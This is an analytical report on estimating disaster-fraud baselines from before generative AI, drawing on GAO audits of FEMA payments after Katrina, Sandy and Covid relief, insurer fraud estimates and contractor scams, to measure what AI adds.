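# Disaster fraud before generative AI: baselines for measuring what AI adds

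## What disaster fraud is and what a baseline has to show

Disaster fraud is deception for gain that exploits a disaster such as a hurricane, flood, fire or earthquake. It includes false claims for emergency aid, inflated insurance claims, contractors who take a deposit and never start work, and collections for charities that do not exist. Relief money attracts fraud because the sums are large and officials have to pay them out quickly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave $3.2 billion to 1.2 million individuals and households after a group of recent disasters that included Hurricanes Helene and Milton and, in 2025, the Los Angeles fires and the July flooding in Texas.

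Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, could make several of these frauds cheaper or more convincing. A count of recent frauds cannot show whether it has, because people defrauded relief funds and survivors long before 2022 and the amount of fraud varies widely between disasters. Measuring what AI adds therefore starts with an estimate of the fraud that would have happened without it.

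### Who pays

Sorting disaster frauds by payer is useful because the payer usually holds the records. Some frauds take money from relief programmes. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, a man obtained more than £95,000 of government support by pretending that he had been sleeping in the building. The case appears in *Fraud in Emergency Management and Recovery* (2020), guidance from the International Public Sector Fraud Forum, a group of officials from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other frauds take money from donors, as when individuals and groups set up fake fundraisers during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20.

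After Hurricane Michael struck Albany, Georgia, in 2018, a fraudster posed as a public adjuster, someone who prepares insurance claims for policyholders, and sent a church's insurer inflated repair claims and forged documents. The insurer paid out millions of dollars, most of which never reached the church. In the most common kind of contractor fraud, survivors themselves pay deposits for repairs to a supposed builder who does no work. GAO's *Disaster Assistance Scams*, published in May 2026, includes both kinds of case.

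That report also distinguishes scams from other fraud, a distinction that recurs throughout the American data. GAO defines fraud as any wilful misrepresentation to obtain something of value, and a scam as fraud that deceives a person into paying or giving away personal information. Its auditors treated scams on individuals separately from schemes against government programmes, so the bogus builder and the fake fundraiser ran scams, but the Grenfell claimant did not. Fraud against private insurers doesn't fit neatly into either group. GAO lists the Albany case as a scam, although the money came from an insurance company.

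Identity theft is harder to classify as either a scam or fraud. A thief who tricks a survivor out of a Social Security number and then applies for aid in that name has both scammed the survivor and defrauded FEMA. The survivor may later apply and find the money gone. If the thief took the number from a data breach instead, nobody deceived the survivor, and an agency could tell the two cases apart only by reading the individual complaint. Most agencies do not try to separate scams from fraud. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumer complaints, told GAO that they had used the two terms interchangeably for decades.

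Criminal law defines disaster fraud differently again. The *Emergency and Disaster Assistance Fraud Penalty Enhancement Act of 2007* created a specific crime of disaster benefit fraud in January 2008. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Fraud in connection with major disaster or emergency benefits*, defines "benefit" to include money or services from the federal government, a state, a local government "or other entity". A count of convictions under this law would start more than two years after Hurricane Katrina and would not show which of these sources provided the benefit.

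Under the definition used here, price gouging is fraud only if the seller also lies. A petrol station that openly doubles its price after a storm may break state law, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Some surveys count gouging as fraud anyway, which makes their totals higher than those of narrower surveys.

### Baseline, counterfactual and uplift

A baseline is the amount and kind of fraud to expect after a given disaster without generative AI. For a disaster that predates generative AI, auditors can estimate it by checking a sample of payments, as GAO did with FEMA's payments after Katrina in 2005. For a disaster that strikes today, the baseline is a counterfactual, the fraud that would have occurred without generative AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from earlier disasters.

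Uplift is the difference between the fraud that occurs with generative AI available and the fraud that would have occurred without it. Write $F_1$ for the fraud that follows a particular disaster when AI is available and $F_0$ for the fraud that follows the same disaster when it is not. Both depend partly on luck, since one energetic fraud ring can move a local total, so the definition uses expected values, written $E$. Uplift can then take the form of a difference $U$ or a ratio $R$:

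$$U = E[F_1] - E[F_0], \qquad R = \frac{E[F_1]}{E[F_0]}.$$

The baseline is $E[F_0]$. If AI has no effect, the difference $U$ is 0 and the ratio $R$ is 1. In general, $U = (R-1)\,E[F_0]$. The difference and the ratio can rank the same effects in opposite orders. In an invented example, AI doubles losses from charity scams from a baseline of $2 million and raises losses from false aid claims by 5 percent from a baseline of $100 million. The ratio is higher for the charity scams (2 against 1.05), but the added losses are larger for the false claims ($5 million against $2 million). Someone studying how AI changes a method of fraud would want the ratio, while an agency deciding where to assign investigators would care more about the difference.

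Both measures compare a world where everyone has AI with one where nobody does. They therefore include the effects of both insurers' AI checks and fraudsters' AI letters, so uplift can be negative.

Evidence that fraudsters use AI is not evidence of uplift either. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reported on a study of malicious email by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. The study put the AI-generated share of spam at 51 percent in April 2025. The share was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which the sender impersonates a colleague or supplier to get a payment. The lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and had not changed their strategies. Some of those emails would have been sent without AI. The gap between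 use and uplift is clearer in a disaster case from GAO's report. Overseas scammers copied a state's emergency website and, on some of the fake pages, put an AI image of the US Vice President next to a donation link. The state attorney general's office got the sites taken down and knew of nobody who had given money.

A rise in fraud after 2022 is not in itself uplift. Suppose a storm in 2021 brought 100,000 applications for aid, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and a storm in 2024 brought 300,000, of which 3,600 were fraudulent. Fraudulent applications more than tripled, mostly because the second storm was bigger. Dividing by exposure, the quantity that makes disasters of different sizes comparable, corrects for this. Here the exposure is the number of applications, and the fraud rates are 1.0 and 1.2 percent. If the 2021 rate is the baseline, the 2024 storm would have produced 3,000 fraudulent applications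 without AI, so uplift would be 600 applications, a ratio of 1.2 to the baseline.

Now suppose that fraud rates in storms before 2022 ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 percent, because some storms hit places with more renters or because FEMA checked identities more loosely in some years. Given this ordinary variation, which would exist without any change in technology, the baseline for the 2024 storm lies between 2,400 and 4,200 fraudulent applications, and uplift between minus 600 and plus 1,200. If FEMA had instead tightened its checks in 2023 enough to bring the rate down to 0.7 percent, AI would account for 1,500 of the 3,600, and the modest rise in the rate would hide most of its effect.

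### When the period before AI ended

A baseline needs frauds from before generative AI, but no single day separates the two periods because the tools reached the public in stages, starting with image generators. On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone with a good graphics card could download and run (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). OpenAI had shown its image generator, DALL·E 2, to 200 artists, researchers and other users that March. By September it had more than 1.5 million users and no waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

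ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and people took some months to adopt it. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in 687,241 consumer finance complaints came from large language models. The method flagged about 1.5 percent of the text before ChatGPT, which is its false alarm rate. The share began to climb three or four months after the release, reached 15.3 percent by August 2023 and stood at 17.7 percent a year later. These were ordinary complainants, and criminals may have adopted the models faster or slower. Even so, a fraud committed in December 2022 very probably did not involve ChatGPT, even though the chatbot was already available.

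The clean period, before generative AI could have contributed to the fraud, ends in mid-2022 for forged photographs and some months later for scam letters. Cheap voice cloning became widely available in early 2023, and agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into general use only around 2025. Because fraudsters in 2024 already had chatbots and cloned voices, comparing 2026 with 2024 would measure what agents add to earlier AI, while comparing 2026 with 2019 would measure the combined effect of agents and earlier AI. Either is reasonable to estimate, provided researchers specify which tools are absent from the counterfactual.

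Hurricane Ian shows that disasters don't divide neatly into those before and after generative AI. It made landfall in Florida on September 28, 2022, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Ian Tropical Cyclone Update* (2022). PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) has the same date, and ChatGPT came out two months later. *Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) reports that the storm did more than $112 billion of damage, the most of any hurricane in Florida's history. Rebuilding after that much damage takes years, so it continued well after ChatGPT's release.

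Fraud after Hurricane Ian also continued into 2024. Between January and April 2023, one unlicensed contractor signed more than 38 contracts in Sarasota County for carports, screen rooms and sheds, took deposits of $1,500 to $15,000, and never began the work. In January 2024, another fraudster posing as a licensed contractor on social media took more than $100,000 from seven people. GAO, which describes both cases, mentions no AI in either, and taking deposits for work hardly requires it. But both cases came after ChatGPT's release, so a researcher who classified all Ian fraud as "before ChatGPT" would misdate them. Fraud can continue even longer after fires, since rebuilding can take two to three years, as a state emergency office told GAO. Contractor fraud after a wildfire in late 2020 could run well into 2023.

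The remedy is to date each fraud by when it happened rather than when the disaster struck, but the records often make this impossible. Aguirre and Lane, in *Fraud in disaster*, studied 275 people charged with crimes after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They wanted the date of each offence but could get only the date of arrest, which came an average of 49 months after the disaster and ranged from 1 to 90 months. At the same pace, the average arrest for a Hurricane Ian fraud would fall in October 2026. Their sample was not random and mixes FEMA's cases with BP's, so the average may not apply to Ian. Even so, counting frauds by year of arrest would place many that happened before generative AI in the years after it arrived.

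### Four questions from the Carnegie workshop

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held a workshop for sixteen investigators and researchers on how to measure changes caused by generative AI. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) came out of that workshop. Beforehand, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure impact. All nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments, and none measured money lost. They tested, for example, whether people could tell AI content from human content, or whether exposure to AI content affected memory.

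The participants agreed that serious measurement requires answering four questions. What method can reliably detect AI content? What is the baseline? Is the system under study controlled, with few inputs, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a whole society? What other factors influence the system, and how can researchers account for them?

AI use is easier to detect in some disaster frauds than in others. An examiner can test the file of a forged invoice, but a phone call usually leaves only the victim's memory. Written complaints are a poor substitute because victims write them, and if close to a fifth of complaint text now comes from chatbots, as Liang and colleagues estimate, a detector run over complaints will mostly find victims using AI. Lai and colleagues suggest starting with fakes that impersonate someone the target knows, since the target can check afterwards whether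 the recording was real. This would work for a call in a grandson's cloned voice asking for money after a flood, but it would not help much with a stranger who claims to be a FEMA inspector.

Baselines are harder to establish for disaster scams than for online scams as a whole. The workshop was fairly hopeful about baselines for scams because scams are illegal, they cost people money, and agencies were tracking them before generative AI existed. But GAO concluded that nobody knows how common disaster scams are, partly because victims under-report them and partly because most federal complaint data do not show whether a scam was related to a disaster. Researchers therefore have to assemble a disaster baseline from several incomplete sources.

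Whether the system is controlled depends largely on who loses the money. A relief programme or an insurer is closer to Carnegie's hospital, because it holds an application, supporting documents and a payment record for every claim, including fraudulent ones it has not yet noticed, and auditors can sample them. Survivors and donors form a sprawling system. They lose money through text messages, social media, crowdfunding pages and doorstep conversations, and no single body sees more than a fraction of the losses. Estimates of uplift should therefore be firmer for fraud on programmes and insurers than for scams on survivors and donors, though much of the public worry about AI concerns scams.

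Fraud and reports of it can change for many reasons besides AI. GAO reported in April 2026 that FEMA had stopped sending staff door to door to sign up survivors, and the Justice Department closed its disaster fraud complaint centre in March 2026. Survivors who no longer expect a FEMA worker at the door might be quicker to suspect an impostor, or might have no real FEMA worker to ask. Either would change the amount of fraud, and the centre's closure could change the number of reports.

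## Fraud against relief programmes and insurers

The best measurement of disaster fraud from before generative AI is GAO's audit of the aid FEMA paid after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the US Gulf Coast in August and September 2005. The auditors investigated each payment in a random sample, visiting addresses and talking to neighbours. Kutz and Ryan (2006) reported the results to Congress in *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief*.

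The money came from FEMA's Individuals and Households Program, which pays survivors for temporary rent, home repairs, lost belongings and other needs that insurance does not cover. In 2005 a household could receive up to $26,200. To get cash out quickly, FEMA gave many households $2,000, called expedited assistance, without first checking every applicant's identity or confirming that the storm had damaged their home. By mid-February 2006 FEMA had made 2.6 million payments worth about $6.3 billion, including $2.3 billion of expedited assistance.

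### What counted as an invalid payment

GAO sampled 250 payments and excluded three because the government had already recovered the money. For the other 247, investigators compared Social Security numbers with official records, searched public records, and interviewed residents and postal officials. A payment failed if its application had any of the faults below.

| Reason for failure | Failed payments | Share of 247 |
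|---|---|---|
| Applicant did not live at the damaged address when the storm struck | 26 | 10.5% |
| (of these, the address did not exist) | 3 | 1.2% |
| An earlier application had the same Social Security number or address | 12 | 4.9% |
| Social Security number never issued, or belonged to someone else | 2 | 0.8% |
| Any of these | 39 | 15.8% |

One payment failed two tests, so the main rows add up to 40. Rounded, the failure rate is the 16 percent that GAO published.

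GAO called these payments "improper and potentially fraudulent". An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, because of a lie, a misunderstanding or a clerical error. The 39 cases probably include all three causes. One case is hard to explain as a mistake. The applicant gave a house number in the 3000s on a street whose numbers stop in the 1000s, supplied a Social Security number that did not match the name, collected $2,000 and then withdrew the application. Another applicant collected $7,328 for a rented house after moving out a month before Katrina, which could be fraud or confusion about the rules.

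FEMA's own staff caused some improper payments. GAO's *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief* (2007) reported at least $3 million in aid to more than 500 ineligible foreign students at four universities. Several students and university officials said that FEMA personnel had told all students they qualified. GAO's separate estimate that 16 percent of payments were improper is not a fraud rate, because GAO tested eligibility and not intent.

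The figure is not an upper limit on fraud either. GAO did not check whether applicants had insurance, whether inspectors had assessed damage correctly, or whether people receiving rent money were also living in hotels at FEMA's expense. One person in the sample, who had received $2,000, told investigators that the hurricane had not damaged his property. His payment passed because his identity and address were genuine. GAO's full report that September, *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006), adds identity theft to the list of omissions. A thief who applied with a real survivor's name, number and address could have passed every test.

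### Why the interval is wider in dollars

For a proportion $p$ estimated from $n$ randomly chosen payments, the simple 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{250}} \approx 0.045,$$

or about 4.5 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 11.5 to 20.5 percent. GAO published 12 to 21 percent. More exact methods shift the range upward slightly in this way when the proportion is well below half.

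The dollar estimate needs another step. GAO added up the dollars in the failed payments and multiplied by the number of payments that each sampled one represented:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i,$$

where $N$ is 2.6 million, $n$ is 250, and $y_i$ is the size of payment $i$ if it failed and zero if it passed. The multiplier is 10,400. Working back from the estimate of $1 billion, the failed payments in the sample came to only about $96,000, or some $2,500 each. Every failed payment of $2,000 added $20.8 million to the estimate, and a single failed payment of $15,000 would have added $156 million. The total therefore depends on how many payments failed and also on how many large ones happened to land in the sample.

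GAO's dollar interval, $600 million to $1.4 billion, is 10 to 22 percent of the $6.3 billion, while its interval for the share of payments is 12 to 21 percent. The dollar interval is wider because payments varied in size. If they had all been the same size, its margin would have been a little under $300 million instead of $400 million. Later accounts of the audit cite both percentage ranges, and both are correct.

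### FEMA's objections

FEMA accepted most of GAO's recommendations but rejected the estimate, mainly because its own historical rate was 1 to 3 percent. The two figures measured different things. FEMA's rate was the share of aid it had marked for recovery after case reviews, computer checks and hotline tips, so it covered only the overpayments FEMA had noticed and would be low if FEMA made few checks. FEMA officials conceded to GAO that the rate was not based on any in-depth statistical analysis. Even the low end of GAO's dollar interval is more than three times the top of FEMA's range.

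FEMA also argued that GAO might have mistaken some valid payments for duplicates, because FEMA's rules allowed members of one household to receive aid separately when a disaster scattered them to different places. GAO replied that it knew the rule and had not counted such cases as duplicates. Even if all 12 duplicate failures had been legitimate payments, the failure rate would still have been about 11 percent.

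A third complaint is stronger. GAO would not show FEMA the cases behind the $1 billion estimate because it was referring them to a federal task force for possible prosecution, so FEMA could not check the 39 judgements the estimate rests on. The published interval covers sampling error but not the possibility that an investigator misjudged a case.

### How people got the money

GAO investigators applied undercover for disaster aid to test how little a fraudster needed to get paid. They claimed for an empty lot in Louisiana. FEMA told them that an inspection had confirmed the damage, but it had relied on computer mapping of a devastated area and nobody had visited. FEMA asked for proof that the applicant lived there, accepted a fake driver's licence and sent $2,358. An inspector for another agency, the Small Business Administration, then reported that the property did not exist, and FEMA sent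 a further rent cheque, bringing the total to nearly $6,000. For a second invented address, FEMA's inspector could not find the house, but FEMA still sent a cheque for $2,000.

The auditors also mined the whole payment database for suspicious patterns. One person had used 13 Social Security numbers, only one of them their own, to collect 26 payments worth about $139,000. Eight people had 24 payments, worth $109,708, sent to a single apartment. One applicant claimed to have lived in a New Orleans cemetery but, according to public records, had lived in West Virginia for the previous five years. FEMA paid out on more than 1,000 applications in the names of prison inmates. One inmate, who had been in a Louisiana prison since 2001, applied by telephone, gave a post office box as his damaged home and received over $20,000.

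These cases are memorable but account for little of the total. Kutz and Ryan put all payments to people who gave a post office box as their home at about $5.3 million, around half a percent of the $1 billion, and some of those payments may have been valid. Most failures in the random sample were more ordinary, with two-thirds involving applicants who had not been living at the address they claimed. The best-known examples, such as the Caribbean holiday and the football season tickets that recipients bought with FEMA debit cards, show how people spent aid they may have been entitled to, so they do not belong in a count of false claims.

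FEMA had few controls against fraudulent applications after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. According to GAO's *Expedited Assistance for Victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006), a contractor checked the identities of people who applied online, and FEMA advised anyone who failed the check to telephone instead. It did not check the identities of telephone applicants, who submitted 60 percent of the 2.5 million applications. Nor did it check whether the damaged addresses existed, for online or telephone applicants. The computer system flagged hundreds of thousands of possible duplicates, but reviewers let many through. To speed up payment, FEMA also switched off the check for people claiming the same property after both storms, and over 7,000 people received aid twice, at a cost of nearly $20 million.

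GAO examined 248 applications in detail and found that 165 contained invalid Social Security numbers. It also tried to verify more than 200 addresses and found that about 80 were bogus. FEMA objected that the cases were unrepresentative, and GAO agreed that it had chosen them as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate a fraud rate. Together with the undercover tests, however, they suggest that better writing or forgeries would have brought fraudsters little extra money in 2005, because FEMA asked for so little proof.

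### How much came back

By November 2006 FEMA had identified about $290 million in overpayments from the two storms and collected about $7 million, which was 2.4 percent of the amount identified and under 1 percent of GAO's estimate. GAO's *Hurricane Sandy* (2014) reports FEMA's figure that it had recovered roughly $60 million by September 2014, nine years after the storms. By then FEMA had also waived about $90 million under a 2011 law that let it forgive some debts, but not those involving fraud.

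Repayment demands after Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, rose just as slowly. Insurance Journal (2014) carried an Associated Press report that FEMA was reviewing about 4,500 households and had asked about 850 of them for $5.8 million. The report described the typical case as an inadvertent breach of the rules or a bureaucratic mistake. Newsday later put FEMA's demands at $23.9 million from 3,644 households. Comparing a recent storm with an older one would require counting repayment demands over the same length of time after each, and even then the totals would reflect FEMA's persistence as much as the amount of fraud.

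### Whether tighter controls lowered the rate

After Katrina, FEMA began checking the identity of telephone applicants as well as online ones in 2006, and by 2008 it required a home inspection before paying rental assistance. GAO tested the new system after Hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008 by submitting ten fraudulent applications. *Hurricanes Gustav and Ike Disaster Assistance* (GAO, 2009) reports that all ten failed the address check at first, five failed the identity check, and the requirement to meet an inspector stopped nine. One inspector went to the address given, found a Texas elementary school, and telephoned to ask where the applicant lived.

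The investigators' tenth application succeeded. They invented a house number on a real street and submitted a home-made utility bill and a tax form showing employment at a fictitious landscaping company. The inspector never met them, but FEMA sent thousands of dollars in rent. In another application they gave a Social Security number beginning with 999 and used a bogus college transcript as proof of identity. FEMA officials said staff looked only for signs of tampering and verified a document further only if they found some. By 2008 forged paperwork had become useful to fraudsters, and basic counterfeiting skills were enough to produce it.

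GAO's ten attempts, one of which succeeded, are too few to estimate a success rate. The 95 percent interval runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and GAO's testers were not a sample of real fraudsters. Better evidence comes from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), FEMA's parent department, which matched the payment records for the 2008 disasters. DHS OIG's *Improvements to Internal Controls for FEMA's Individuals and Households Program Registration Process* (2009) found virtually no payments to people with invalid or duplicate Social Security numbers, according to GAO's later summary. The inspector general attributed this mainly to the inspections. FEMA had also not activated expedited assistance for Gustav and Ike, a type of payment that accounted for 17 of the 39 failures in the Katrina sample.

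For Sandy, GAO identified $39 million at risk of being improper or fraudulent, 2.7 percent of more than $1.4 billion, and compared this with 10 to 22 percent for Katrina and Rita. The comparison overstates the improvement because the methods differed. After Sandy, GAO checked FEMA's records against Social Security, prison and mortgage data and looked for bank accounts, telephone numbers and addresses shared by several applicants, rather than drawing a random sample and visiting addresses. Such matching will usually miss the most common problem in the Katrina sample, applicants who claimed a real house but lived elsewhere.

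A fairer comparison leaves out the tests that GAO ran in only one of the two audits. Without the residence test, 14 of the 247 Katrina payments failed, about 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent. The Sandy total includes two insurance categories that GAO did not test after Katrina. Without them, at most $27.6 million remains, or 1.9 percent of the aid. By this rough comparison, invalid identities and duplicates fell from about 6 percent of payments after Katrina to about 2 percent of aid dollars after Sandy. That drop is still large, but much smaller than the unadjusted drop from 16 percent to 2.7 percent.

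The Sandy figure also includes some valid payments. Most of the $39 million went to 2,610 people whose details did not match Social Security's records or who appeared in its file of deaths. FEMA rechecked 41 of them, and all 41 passed its own test. It suggested that most of the mismatches came from people who had changed their names when they married or divorced. GAO expected some of the payments to prove valid, and FEMA said at least $6.1 million of them were.

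The clearest improvement between Katrina and Sandy was in payments to people using invented Social Security numbers. GAO's Katrina estimate implies about 20,800 payments to applicants with invalid numbers. After Sandy, GAO found 14 payments, to ten people, that involved numbers nobody had ever held. The Katrina estimate is based on two sampled payments, one or both of which may have involved someone else's number. Still, even its lower confidence limit, about 0.1 percent, would correspond to around 180 of Sandy's 183,000 recipients, compared with the ten GAO found. The controls very probably reduced crude identity fraud, but how much they reduced false claims of residence is unknown.

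### Insurance that applicants did not mention

FEMA may not pay for damage that insurance has already covered, but it had no way to verify applicants' statements that they had no insurance. DHS OIG's *FEMA Faces Challenges in Verifying Applicants' Insurance Policies* (2015) matched Hurricane Sandy payments against a database of private claims maintained by the insurer-funded National Insurance Crime Bureau. It found that about $250 million in aid went to 29,763 applicants who had also made a private claim.

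That sum is about 17 percent of all Sandy aid, but most of it is weak evidence of fraud. The great majority of these applicants had told FEMA they were insured, and many may have been entitled to help because an ordinary homeowner's policy does not cover floods. The suspicious group is the 2,289 people who had declared no property insurance. They received $17.5 million, about 1.2 percent of the aid, and even in that group most of the matches were to car insurance claims.

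The inspector general then reviewed 41 files in detail, chosen from applicants who had received at least $15,000, and found improper or duplicate payments in 13. It described only one of the 13 as fraudulent, a case of $23,100 in rental assistance. Several of the others were $10,000 payments for cars whose loans an insurer had already settled. Because the auditors selected for large payments, the 13-in-41 rate cannot be generalized to other applicants.

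DHS OIG (2020) shows how much fraud estimates depend on the definition used. It examined the $7.4 billion that FEMA paid for home repairs from 2003 to 2018 and classed more than $3 billion of it, around 40 percent, as improper and potentially fraudulent, largely because FEMA had not collected proof from people who said they were uninsured. Under federal guidance, agencies should count a payment without adequate documents as improper, whether or not the recipient told the truth. A researcher who compared this 40 percent with the 2.7 percent for Sandy might conclude that fraud had risen sharply, even though the two audits cover some of the same payments.

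### The 2017 hurricanes and later storms

Figures for the aid paid after Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017 mostly describe eligibility. The homeland security news site HSToday, summarising GAO's review, reported that survivors received about $6 billion from 2016 to 2018 and that FEMA found 2.4 million of 4.4 million applicants ineligible. The common reasons were too little damage and missing evidence. Applicants refused for these reasons had not necessarily lied, so the refusals do not measure attempted fraud.

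For disasters declared between January 2018 and November 2021, HSToday reports 2.7 million applicants, 1.4 million authorised inspections and 710,000 approvals, again citing GAO. These counts can serve as denominators for fraud rates. The same number of frauds would produce a rate nearly four times as high per approved applicant as per applicant, so a study has to use one or the other throughout.

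In the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018, Congress asked for an error rate, but the inspector general could not supply a proper one. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Waiver Authority under Disaster Recovery Reform Act 2018* explains that FEMA's data system does not record this aid in a way that allows the percentage paid in error over a 12-month period to be calculated accurately, so the auditors used an alternative estimate. Other agencies had similar trouble, and GAO's *Disaster Relief* (2015) called for better methods of estimating improper payments from Sandy funds. A researcher would most want a baseline from the years just before generative AI, but the records for those years do not support a close equivalent of the 2006 sample.

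### Covid-19 relief

Covid-19 relief shows how far identity fraud could grow without generative AI. Bernard, an official of the DHS inspector general's office, told a congressional committee that in August 2020 the President directed FEMA to pay up to $44 billion from its disaster fund to people who had lost work. FEMA delivered this Lost Wages Assistance through the states' unemployment insurance systems, and Bernard called its eligibility controls ineffective. The inspector general's 2022 audit of 21 state agencies found more than $3.7 billion in improper payments.

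The unemployment systems lost much more. GAO estimated in 2023 that 11 to 15 percent of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or $100 billion to $135 billion, was lost to fraud. For pandemic loans and grants to businesses, the Small Business Administration's inspector general put potentially fraudulent payments at over $200 billion, while the agency put likely fraud at $36 billion. As in 2006, the auditor's figure was several times the agency's, so a baseline that mixes auditors' and agencies' estimates would show changes in fraud that never happened.

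Britain had a similar problem. Its business department estimated that 11 percent of Bounce Back Loans, the emergency lending to small firms, were fraudulent, worth about £4.9 billion. This estimate is a useful check on the American figures, but it also comes from the pandemic. For floods and fires outside the United States, individual prosecutions such as the Grenfell case are much easier to find than fraud rates.

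Stolen identities, online forms and weak checks made the American fraud possible. Names and Social Security numbers were already on sale after years of data breaches, and the largest new unemployment programme at first did not require applicants to prove their past earnings. The Labor Department's inspector general found one Social Security number used on claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid. A simple script can submit the same form thousands of times without a language model. The main programmes closed in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

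The estimated fraud rate of 11 to 15 percent in American pandemic unemployment benefits lies within the Katrina range of 10 to 22 percent. Most of the invalid Katrina applications came from people claiming for houses where they did not live, while organised groups did much of the pandemic fraud. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because GAO estimated fraud in the unemployment programme and invalid applications after Katrina. They do suggest that programmes that pay quickly with weak identity checks can lose a tenth or more of their money by conventional means.

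The pandemic also complicates any comparison of fraud before and after generative AI. Groups that learned to file false claims in bulk in 2020 had the methods, stolen data and money to target hurricane aid afterwards. If identity fraud against FEMA were higher in 2024 than in 2019, some of the increase could come from these groups' experience rather than from AI.

### What insurers' figures are worth

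The most commonly quoted fraud rate for insurers, 10 percent, comes from a rule of thumb for the whole industry. The Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, has long estimated that fraud makes up around 10 percent of what American property and casualty insurers spend on paying and handling claims. That estimate covers car accidents and burglaries as well as storms, and it relies on the industry's own judgement of how much fraud it suffers. The National Insurance Crime Bureau has applied a rate of up to 10 percent to a year's insured catastrophe losses, which gives totals of around $9 billion.

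This calculation uses no information about a disaster except its size. It would give the same percentage for a hurricane with widespread fraud as for one with none, and the same before and after ChatGPT, so it cannot serve as a baseline. Headlines about record disaster insurance fraud usually mean that storms did more insured damage.

The FBI says in its public guide to insurance fraud that such fraud may have accounted for as much as $6 billion after Hurricane Katrina, and compares this with the $80 billion that the government appropriated for reconstruction. Private insurers bear most insurance fraud, so the appropriation is the wrong denominator. Measured against the $34.4 billion of insured losses that the FBI also quotes, $6 billion would be about 17 percent instead of 7.5 percent. The $6 billion figure is an upper bound, and the FBI gives no method for it.

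The true share of fraud after a disaster could be above or below 10 percent. Insurers under pressure to settle thousands of claims may inspect less, and real damage makes it easy to add a few items that the storm did not damage. But a hurricane also brings many genuine claims, which lower the fraudulent share even if the number of frauds rises. The share also depends heavily on whether the count includes policyholders who pad a real loss or only those who invent one.

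The gap in the evidence covers a large amount of money. After Sandy, the federal flood insurance programme paid $8.2 billion in claims, nearly six times the household aid that GAO examined. If half a percent of that had been lost to fraud, it would have cost about as much as the $39 million that GAO flagged. Reopening a random sample of closed catastrophe claims, as GAO did with FEMA's payments, would give insurers a usable fraud rate. The percentages they quote in public do not come from such a sample.

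## Scams on survivors and donors

Researchers who study scams on survivors and donors have no claim files to sample, so they rely on prosecutions, complaints and a few surveys. Those sources show in detail how the scams worked before generative AI, but they give only a rough idea of how many people lost money.

### Contractor fraud

The usual contractor scam has changed little in twenty years. After Hurricane Charley struck Florida in August 2004, the head of the National Insurance Crime Bureau described it in Insurance Journal's *NICB* (2004). A supposed contractor convinces a homeowner that repairs cannot begin without a large deposit, often starts the job, and then disappears. Starting the work lets the fraudster ask for a second payment and makes the fraud hard to distinguish from an ordinary dispute with a bad builder.

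The Los Angeles Times' *Homeowners Fall Prey to the Con After the Storm* (2006) describes how a contractor defrauded Wanda and William Mason, whose New Orleans house had flooded. They found him through relatives whose house he was already repairing. He had a website, business cards and a Louisiana licence. They paid $10,000 towards a $65,250 job, and his crew spent less than a week laying electrical wires without connecting them. He then collected another $6,000 and vanished. The relatives had paid the same company $56,000. Better software might have improved the website, but the family recommendation and the repairs under way at the relatives' house probably did more to persuade the Masons.

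Other fraudsters take deposits and do none of the work, as the Sarasota contractor did after Hurricane Ian. According to GAO, the contractor collected over $100,000 in deposits on more than 38 contracts within four months. That is roughly ten contracts a month, with an average deposit of about $2,600 if the total was close to $100,000. The contractor pleaded no contest, and a court imposed five years in prison and $212,418 in restitution. After the 2018 California wildfires, another fraudster used a real contractor's licence number to win subcontracts from a construction company rebuilding houses. The company noticed the shoddy work and fired the fraudster, who kept $17,000 and later received a sentence of seven years and eight months.

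In a less obvious version, the contractor collects the full price but does not pay the subcontractors, who then file liens, legal claims on the house that make it difficult to sell. *Scam victims sought* (Lodge, 2009) reported that homeowners could protect themselves by insisting on a signed waiver that made the contractor alone responsible for those bills.

Official counts rose sharply after Katrina, but they mix fraud with poor workmanship. By September 2006 Louisiana's licensing board had issued about 3,500 citations to contractors since the storm, compared with 1,500 to 1,800 a year before it. The storms had damaged more than 200,000 homes in the state, so more building work alone could have doubled citations. The state attorney general's office had 183 open criminal investigations and had made 20 related arrests. The head of its consumer section told the Los Angeles Times that most cases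 seemed to be disputes about quality, delay or cost.

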